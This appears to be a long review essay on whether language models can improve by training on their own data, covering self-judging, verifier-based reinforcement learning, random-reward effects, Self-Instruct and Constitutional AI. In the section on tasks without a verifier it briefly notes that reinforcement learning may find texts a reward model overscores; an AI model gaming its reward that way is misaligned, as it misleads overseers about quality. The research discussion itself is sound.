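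More recent work shows that models can recognise facts they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off.

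The same pattern appeared in commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted true ones 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. If it judged its own guesses equally well, keeping only those it accepted would raise the share of correct scores from 50% to about 87%.

It probably would not judge them equally well, however, because the experimenters supplied the false scores, whereas a model's own wrong guess is a score it already finds plausible. Another of their tests suggests that plausible errors are harder to reject. The researchers asked models whether a song had held a certain position in the American music charts in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than one picked at random from the top ten.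 In the trivia experiment by Song and colleagues, each model judged only its own answers, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on its own verdicts, so nobody yet knows how much of this gap self-training could use. Their results suggest that general ability is the wrong thing to measure for factual questions. A model that has seen a fact too rarely in training can neither recall nor recognise it, and one that has seen it often can do both. Self-judging can help only between these extremes, and where a fact falls depends largely on how much was written about it. Self-judging is especially risky when facts change. After the researchers replaced an invented answer with a new one and trained further, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct, so their verdicts could not have filtered out the old one.

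Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where judging a solution should be much easier than finding one. A short program can quickly check that every row, column and quadrant contains the numbers 1 to 4. Most models still gained nothing from selection. Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of the puzzles without selection and 25.8% with it, and Llama-3.1 70B improved from 1.7% to 7.2%. Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse with selection, so even models of that size can evidently fail at this check. The group suspects that pretraining data contain many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudokus.

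### Knights and Knaves

Measuring the gap shows what selection could achieve, but not what happens when a model trains on the selected data. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports experiments that compared this kind of training with training on true labels. The task was Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle in which every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model must work out who is which from their statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies everybody correctly.

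The researchers trained instruction-tuned models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, a model wrote eight answers and judged each of them sixteen times. The preference pairs ranked answers it mostly judged correct above answers it mostly judged incorrect, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its answers for up to four rounds, and each pair ranked a revision it judged correct above an earlier answer it had judged incorrect.

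| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | True labels | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The last column shows the better of the two self-judged gains as a share of the gain from one round of training on true labels. This share rises from 13% to 87% as starting accuracy rises. It does not always rise with model size, since the 7B Qwen model had a much lower share than the 4B Gemma model.

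The smallest model's gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence that self-training helped, because it comes from the best of four settings for how many favourable verdicts an answer needed. In the other three, accuracy fell to between 5.6% and 6.5%. The model's judging was not the only obstacle, since using true labels also raised its accuracy by less than 5 points, no doubt partly because it wrote so few right answers to learn from.

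The researchers also tested the judges directly, on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The 4B model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, and the 1B model accepted 16 and 15. At these rates, given a preference pair with one right and one wrong answer, the 4B model would put the right answer first about 60% of the time and the 1B model about 52%. A difference of a few answers in 50 could easily be due to chance, so the training results are stronger evidence. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Learning to solve the puzzles apparently made it a better judge of them, though the test used training puzzles and may overstate its ability.

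To revise its answers, a model must also be able to use criticism. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers but made 12 of 59 right ones wrong. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected, which helps explain why revision did not help it.

The gains were much smaller on general mathematics. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and other questions without a simple answer to check against. Its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and on problems that involve tables from 84.5% to 87.4%, while GSM8K stayed at about 89%. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples brought little further improvement and lowered two of the scores. The researchers suspect that the model could not tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, but they say they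 cannot separate this from the effect of training on one kind of question and testing on another.

### The proposed threshold

From the Gemma results, the researchers infer that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. The figures in the table are consistent with a marked change between 17% and 31%. However, they cover only one kind of puzzle and four models, and the Qwen model improved by two points despite starting well below 30%.

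It is also unclear which accuracy the threshold refers to. The 30% is an average over puzzles with two to eight people, but the models judged only answers to puzzles with two or three. On those, Gemma 3 4B was already right 62% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B about 40% and Gemma 3 1B 21%. The same experiments could therefore support a threshold of 50%.

Starting accuracy affects how many pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, but whether those pairs are ranked correctly depends on the judge. A model that can solve a puzzle can usually check one, but a model that rarely solves them can sometimes check them too. Qwen-2 72B got 8.8% of Sudokus right at first, and selecting among its own answers nearly tripled that share. Llama-2 13B, which answered 21.6% of GSM8K questions correctly, had small gains from selection under nearly every method of judging. Both results were measured before any training,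 so they show that a model with accuracy below 30% can judge answers usefully, but not how much it would learn from those judgments.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports some success in training small models on their own judgments. The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers prompted each model to check its own expressions against the rules and rewarded it according to its verdicts. Base models of 1.7B and 4B both improved. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size improved with both, from just above 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The researchers conclude that the ability to follow instructions is the key to this kind of training. That fits the distinction between general skills and skill at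 the task, but the result doesn't test a 30% threshold because the instruction-tuned model started above 60%.

In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5B instruction-tuned Qwen model was trained on medical and scientific questions with itself as judge. It did nearly as well as with much larger judges of up to 30B. *On the Generalization Gap* likewise cites several studies with gains at 1.5B and 3B, but acknowledges that the result may depend heavily on the subject and the model family.

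Creative writing is closer to the email task, and it has no right answers from which to calculate a starting accuracy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed copy of each original model to compare pairs of stories written by the model in training. The copy judged the stories on criteria such as plot and character, with a new criterion added every 100 steps. A different model then compared the trained model's stories with the original's. In the Qwen3 family, the trained model's win rate rose steadily with size, from 54.6% at 0.6B to 75.2% at 14B, with no sign of a threshold. A 3B Llama model reached 76.4%, higher than any of the Qwen models. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained 4B model's stories 70.5% of the time.

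However, somebody had to write the criteria. A fixed rubric is an outside signal in Li and colleagues' terms, and here it defined a good story for the judge. Even with a rubric, when Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Somebody who wanted a model to write emails in their own voice would have to describe that voice in a list of criteria, which may well be harder than writing a few emails.

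These experiments suggest that whether self-training helps depends on the model's ability, but they show no common cut-off. The model must be skilled enough to judge the specific task in the way the training requires. Neither its size nor its score at producing answers is a reliable substitute for measuring that skill.

### What further rounds add

Repeated self-training might improve a weak model substantially if the model becomes a better judge as it trains. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Gemma 3 4B scored 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. It scored 53.2% when the second round used true labels instead. Training on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five gave 44.8%, slightly better than repetition, while mixing the two kinds from the start gave 41.1%. On the hardest puzzles, with six to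 eight people, the model never scored much above 20% with self-judged training, compared with about 30% for the best schedules that included true labels.

Studies disagree on whether larger models can keep improving for longer. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B, the gap disappeared at about the same rate in all of them. In *Tool-R0* (2026), models invented tasks involving software tools and then practised solving them. The weaker models stopped improving within a few rounds, while the stronger ones improved more slowly and for longer. The study did not include enough repeated runs for a full error analysis.

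He and colleagues found the reverse when they used no separate judgment and rewarded a model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. At first, this worked as well as training on true labels. Later, the model's answers became more and more consistent while its accuracy fell. Smaller models stayed stable longer than larger ones, with Qwen3 1.7B lasting well after the 4B version had failed. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. Whether size helps or hurts seems to depend on where the reward comes from.

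In one experiment, they picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained a model to agree with that answer. The model still improved on separate competition problems. A rise in test scores after training therefore doesn't prove that the judgments used to train the model were right.

A model can also succeed too rarely to learn from its own experience. In *S3Gym* (2026), Qwen3 8B trained on its own play in seven games. It improved substantially at a game about trust but got worse at *Plants vs. Zombies*, and in some games its score stayed at zero.

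Before any training, Gemma 3 4B solved 78.0% of Knights and Knaves puzzles at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), but a single attempt succeeded only 31.0% of the time. The model could therefore find the right answer to most puzzles but had trouble picking it out. Three rounds of self-training raised the single-attempt rate to 44.1% and left pass@32 almost unchanged at 78.8%, so the model had learned to give the right answer more often on puzzles it could already solve.

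Song and colleagues found that self-training can even narrow the range of problems a model solves. When Qwen-1.5 7B trained on answers that it had judged correct, its single attempts at GSM8K succeeded more often, but it solved a smaller share of the questions at least once in many attempts. The same happened when the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B judged the answers, because on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. The share did not decline when the group checked answers against the true ones.

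## Self-generated data checked by an external verifier

On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, every model learned more from true labels than from its own verdicts. With an external verifier, a model doesn't need to recognise good answers, only to produce one occasionally. A model that starts out very badly may therefore still learn from its own attempts, which is the strongest objection to the claim that synthetic data can improve a model only at tasks it already performs well.

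### Chess from random moves

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess without copying human games or a stronger program. Its neural network started with random parameters, so it played almost randomly at first. After less than a day of training on several thousand specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program.

For each position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every legal move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before it moves, the program looks ahead through several hundred positions, spending more of the search on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far. Let $q_a$ be the share of the search that went to move $a$. The program picks its move according to these shares and plays both sides to the end of the game, when the rules of chess determine the result $z$. Training then adjusts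 the network to reduce, for every position in the game,

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a q_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Reducing the squared difference improves the forecast. Reducing the rest moves the network's choices toward those of the search, which are usually better because the search has looked ahead. The improved network then plays the next games.

The result $z$ is correct however badly both sides played. Even random players checkmate each other occasionally, so the network has some wins and losses to learn from at the beginning. Because its opponent is always about as good as it is, it can still win or lose as it improves. No model involved could play chess well at the start, so AlphaZero disproves the strong claim as a general statement about data that models generate. AlphaZero is a less reliable guide to language models, because a hard mathematics problem does not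 become easier when the solver is weak.

### From STaR to verifiable rewards

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The method needs a set of problems with known answers and a few worked examples for the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, and a program discards every attempt with a wrong answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning that led to correct answers produces a new model, which tries the problems again.

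The hint lets the model learn from problems it could not solve, but reasoning that starts from the answer may be unsound. Even without a hint, flawed reasoning can reach the correct answer, and a program that compares only answers will keep that reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the same kind of check and also learns from the failures. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, or if its code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts, so the training is on-policy.

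A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), decides how hard to push each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the attempt's weight is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

When 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1 and each failure −1. When only one succeeds, its weight is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. When all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero in this case.

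### When success is rare or absent

If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is 28% when $p$ is 2%, but only 0.16% when $p$ is 0.01%. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained on 48 problems at a time with 16 attempts at each. At a 2% success rate, about 13 of the 48 problems would produce a successful attempt to learn from in each training step. At 0.01%, only one problem would produce one about every 13 steps.

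Training with an external verifier can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. In experiments with RARO, a method for learning from demonstrations, a comparison model trained with a verifier improved from 2.0% to 57.7% on the number game Countdown. Coverage theory similarly measures the difficulty of self-training by how many samples it takes to get a good answer, but it judges answers by the model's own probabilities instead of an external verifier.

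Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a model almost never succeeds. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the solutions and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in training. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept every tape containing a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3 4B, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not help.

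The group then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved hardly any puzzles completely. The researchers then switched back to a pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough for the pass-or-fail reward to work.

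"Absent" here means too rare to observe. All 12,800 attempts (128 on each of 100 test puzzles) failed, which is still compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but it isn't practical to sample until an answer appears if that happens once in a billion attempts.

Partial credit does not always help. In a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the model passed slightly more tests but never solved a puzzle. Practising on easier puzzles first was another option, but it worked only with the right ones. After training on pattern-matching puzzles, the model mastered the colour-sequence family. Training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not have this effect. The model evidently needed related skills it could combine, but it did not need to be able to solve the target puzzles beforehand.

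### New ability or better odds?

Verified training may teach a model nothing new and only make it produce, on the first attempt, answers that would otherwise have taken it many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

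The trained models were better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning after RLVR "remains bounded by that of its base model".

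Guessing can't explain the whole result, although a model with many attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems. AIME had only six clear cases, and the reasoning was sound in five. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

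Their evidence that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model is weaker. They found that these solutions were quite probable under the base model, but they checked only two problems.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result doesn't support the claim that a model must already perform well. If training turns one success in 256 attempts into success on most attempts, users get a large improvement from a model that only had to succeed occasionally at the start.

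#### Replies from longer training and new tasks

Several groups have replied that the limit comes from how developers usually train models. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and reported gains on puzzles that the base model did badly on, including two-dimensional letter puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to a lack of reward on the problems that most need new reasoning, because every attempt at them fails. It proposes training in stages. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training a model on sub-tasks it can already solve lets it solve larger problems whose solutions the base model did not contain.

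The *Manufactoria* result is clearer than most because the base model solved nothing in 128 attempts and the trained one solved nearly everything. To test how far such learning carries over, Sun and colleagues also trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. On new problems that combined two complications, the model succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost never. It still nearly always failed when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as recognizing that a certain starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever.

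In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small artificial setting in which they could check every step. They trained a transformer from scratch on strings of letters and on rules that replace one letter with several, or several with one. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

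Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, 16 attempts were enough to solve such problems. The researchers could see how the model improved. During training, it first became more reliable at single steps and later began to merge them. For example, it replaced "bae" directly with "a" instead of turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a", as the rules require. It reused these shortcuts on other problems.

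Fine-tuning only on successful attempts, much as STaR does, helped faster at first but then levelled off. It trained the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including illegal steps that happened to leave the final letter correct. GRPO gradually removed many of these steps because it makes steps less likely when they are more common in failures than in successes.

The pretraining data also mattered. The model reliably developed shortcuts only if reductions often followed one another in that data. A model that had seen about as many reductions, but more of them in isolation, developed hardly any shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning combines components the base model already has.

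They found something similar when Qwen3 4B simplified logical circuits, after a first stage of fine-tuning that showed it only single steps. In the four groups of problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, it rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems in each group, with only 16 attempts at each problem. It also applied a shortcut that training never demonstrated or required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. In both experiments, though, the problems were difficult because the length of answers was limited. The starting models might well have solved more of them with longer answers, so they gained a more compact method for work they could already partly do.

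#### Gains from random rewards

Results on standard mathematics tests are harder to interpret because training with random rewards can also raise scores. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, adds that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

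One explanation involves clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, often to 20% either way. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% because it would exceed 1, so only the lower limit restrains it. Random updates then tend to favour tokens that were already likely. In this model, they would favour its habit of reasoning in computer code, which works well on these problems.

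Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and incorrect rewards and again found gains for Qwen but not for Llama. It also notes that a mismatch in prompt format probably made Qwen's initial accuracy look too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

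Neither explanation is conclusive. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be free of contamination, and suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The review cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two versions of one OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining and trained them on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the difference must come from what each version had learned before.

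Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so any lasting gain from them must come from something the model already had. This partly supports Yue and colleagues, but it also weakens their evidence, because most of their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models, and a model that has memorised an answer may well produce it once in 256 attempts. Memorisation is less of a concern for the results on *Manufactoria* and the letter strings, because the researchers had invented those problems.

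#### The position in late 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues still described the question as open in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, after removing the test problems they found in the training data, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs both the base model and the trained model at every step. If the two models disagree about the best next token, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

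| Share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows show the same pattern as in 2025. Training nearly doubled single-attempt accuracy, but the advantage was gone by 256 attempts. The hybrid used the trained model's choice for only about 4% of its tokens but recovered about nine tenths of the gain. With 256 attempts, it solved more problems than either the trained model or the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

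The trained model's useful decisions are therefore few, but they aren't easy to imitate. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy by more than half. Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening, which makes the base model favor answers to which it already assigns high probability. This helped somewhat on MATH-500 but didn't consistently help on AIME. The verifier must have contributed something beyond the base model's own probabilities, even if the base model could already produce every solution.

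On ordinary mathematics problems, RLVR seems mainly to help a model reliably solve problems it could already solve sometimes. On tasks designed so that the base model almost always fails, RLVR can produce methods that the base model almost never used, provided the model has the component skills and gets some initial reward. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't establish what RLVR adds to the largest current models.

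### Priming a model to learn

Two models with equally low scores can respond very differently to the same training with a verifier. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

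The researchers suspected that the difference came from how the models worked through a problem. They had another language model count four habits in the answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals and reasoning backwards from the target. Qwen did all four much more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with an increase in checking and backtracking.

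To test whether the habits caused the improvement, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, following instructions on which habits to display. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

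Gandhi and colleagues then used only solutions that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama did just as well as it had with correct ones. It learned how to search from the examples and which searches succeeded from the verifier. This result fits poorly with the distillation form of the strong claim, which requires the model supplying the data to perform the task well, because all the supplied answers were wrong. But Claude had to know what checking and backtracking look like, and it was far more capable than Llama.

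The habits also helped only if they suited the game. Reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking in the primed Llama, while the other two habits faded when all four had been in the examples. The priming data came from Countdown itself, so the researchers also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, which Qwen-2.5-32B had selected and rewritten to contain the habits. Llama again matched the smaller Qwen model after reinforcement learning, but it improved little when trained on similar text with few of the habits. The experiments used two small models and one game, and the researchers leave open which habits would matter in creative writing.

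*SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, in robotics, of whether demonstrations can help a model that gets zero reward. It started with a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions and had learned a set of simulated tasks from human demonstrations. When the objects were in new places or the goals had changed, the model failed all 50 trials on 27 of 57 tasks.

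Reinforcement learning with a reward for success raised the success rate above zero on 10 of the 27 tasks that had started at zero, but three other tasks fell to zero. The researchers then built an automated teacher, a scripted controller that reads the exact position of every object from the simulator. When an attempt fails, a language model uses the log and images to revise the plan. The teacher succeeded on roughly two thirds of its attempts, and the researchers kept only the successes, 50 for each task.

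| | Tasks with at least one success, of 57 | Average success, objects moved | Average success, goals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 37 | 41.9% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 57 | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 57 | 97.8% | 97.1% |

The final models were far more reliable than their teacher. Their success rate before reinforcement learning made little difference to the final result, as long as they sometimes succeeded. Among the tasks with moved objects, those with initial success rates below 50% reached 97.0% on average, compared with 98.4% for those that started higher.

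The quality of the demonstrations also mattered less once a verifier was available. On the original tasks, fine-tuning on the teacher's demonstrations gave 56.7% success, compared with 97.7% for the same number of human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised success to 96.0% for the model trained on the teacher's demonstrations and barely changed it for the one trained on human demonstrations. Kingetsu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator of the task. In early trials, their model did not succeed when it controlled a real robot using the robot's own cameras, although movements planned in the simulator did work on the real arm.

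### Where nobody can write the check

Mathematics and programming suit this training because the outcome of an attempt is easy to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts such tasks with those for which developers must first build a reward model from human preferences. Writing an email in one person's voice is a task of the second kind, because there is no answer key to compare the email with and no program can test whether it works.

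A verifier could compare the model's email with one that the person really wrote. If it required an exact match, almost every attempt would fail, since even the person would not write the same email twice, and the model would have practically no reward to learn from. If it accepted emails that were similar enough, somebody would have to define similarity. A verifier can count words or look for favourite phrases, but an email could pass every such test and still sound like somebody else. Partial credit worked in *Manufactoria* because each passed test showed that a program handled one more tape correctly, but there is no comparable way to measure partial success at matching a person's voice.

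The person could judge the emails instead, but reinforcement learning needs a great many judgments. The successful *Manufactoria* run took about 550 steps of 768 attempts each, or more than 420,000 attempts, before the breakthrough. At ten seconds per email, judging that many would take nearly 1,200 hours. Developers can train a reward model on a smaller number of human choices, but the model can make mistakes, and reinforcement learning may find texts that it scores too highly. People also disagree about which answer is right on questions of values, so even unlimited human judgments would not settle it.

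Demonstrations are easier to get. Most people have already written many emails, and a few of those can show a model how it should sound. But in the Countdown and robot experiments, demonstrations only gave the model a start. Most of the improvement came afterwards, from practice checked by a verifier, and personal writing has no such verifier.

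## Instructions, critiques and preferences written by a model

Where no program can check the result, developers have used language models since 2022 to write training tasks, criticise answers and choose between them. The critics' claim is mainly about these methods, each of which needs something different from the model.

### Self-Instruct

A base model may ignore a plain request but carry it out well when the prompt also contains a few worked examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used this ability, called in-context learning, to produce training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example of a correct response. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and the model continued the list with new ones.

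With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For classification tasks it had to write the answer first, because otherwise most of its inputs had the same correct answer. For instance, when it wrote the input first for a task about detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote sentences without errors. Simple rules removed malformed examples and instructions too similar to earlier ones, but no step checked whether the answers were right. The group then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions.

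The group tested the resulting model on 119 unfamiliar tasks, scoring its answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched a reference answer. GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human-written data. But when one of the researchers reviewed 200 of the generated examples, only 58% had an acceptable answer.

Training GPT-3 on its own data, much of it wrong, therefore greatly improved its performance on tasks where it had scored very badly. But the initial score understates what GPT-3 could do. An 11B base model, a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7 on the same test. Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. The gains on this test also levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which suggests that GPT-3 mainly learned to answer the request and then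 stop. It could already do many of the tasks when the prompt contained examples, and training made the examples unnecessary.

Correct answers still mattered, as GPT-3 did 10 points better in human ratings when fine-tuned on a version of the data in which a newer InstructGPT model had rewritten all the answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Self-Instruct works best for large models, though they did not test this. They note that fine-tuning on human-written instructions also helps large models more. They expect their method to help least with requests that are rare in the pretraining data.

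More recent work has had to control how difficult the tasks are. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, Kimi-K2.6, to write questions for training Qwen3.5 4B. When Kimi-K2.6 was only asked to write questions about computer science papers, the questions were too easy. The 4B model scored 0.68 out of 1 on them, and a 397B model scored only 0.70. The questions about legal documents were too hard. The 4B model scored 0.16 on them, and many of its attempts scored zero, which gave GRPO little training signal.

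The group then had both Qwen models try each question, and Kimi kept writing new ones until the results were suitable. This took between six and seven rounds on average for the computer science papers. On a separate set of the harder questions, the 4B model scored 0.37 before training, 0.50 after training on 1,300 questions from simple prompting, and 0.63 after training on 1,300 from the longer process. Kimi also graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Even so, a model that can easily answer a question may be poor at judging whether a weaker model would learn from it.

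### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without having people label any answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles and used a language model to apply them. They started with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it often complied with harmful requests.

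In the first stage, the assistant answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app, then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against the break-in. The group repeated the critique and revision four times for each request, then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

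In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model is given both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become a preference label. The group trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. In comparisons, people judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm.

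The assistant had to understand instructions to critique and to revise, and it sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision until the researchers added examples to the prompt. It also had to write an acceptable answer once told what was wrong, and the judge had to recognise the less harmful of two answers. Human feedback had already taught the assistant to follow instructions, so the experiment shows how a capable assistant can change its behaviour. It doesn't show how to make a weak assistant capable.

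The group tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. On 438 pairs of answers, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one, and reasoning before choosing helped the larger models significantly. The group expected models above 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on human preferences.

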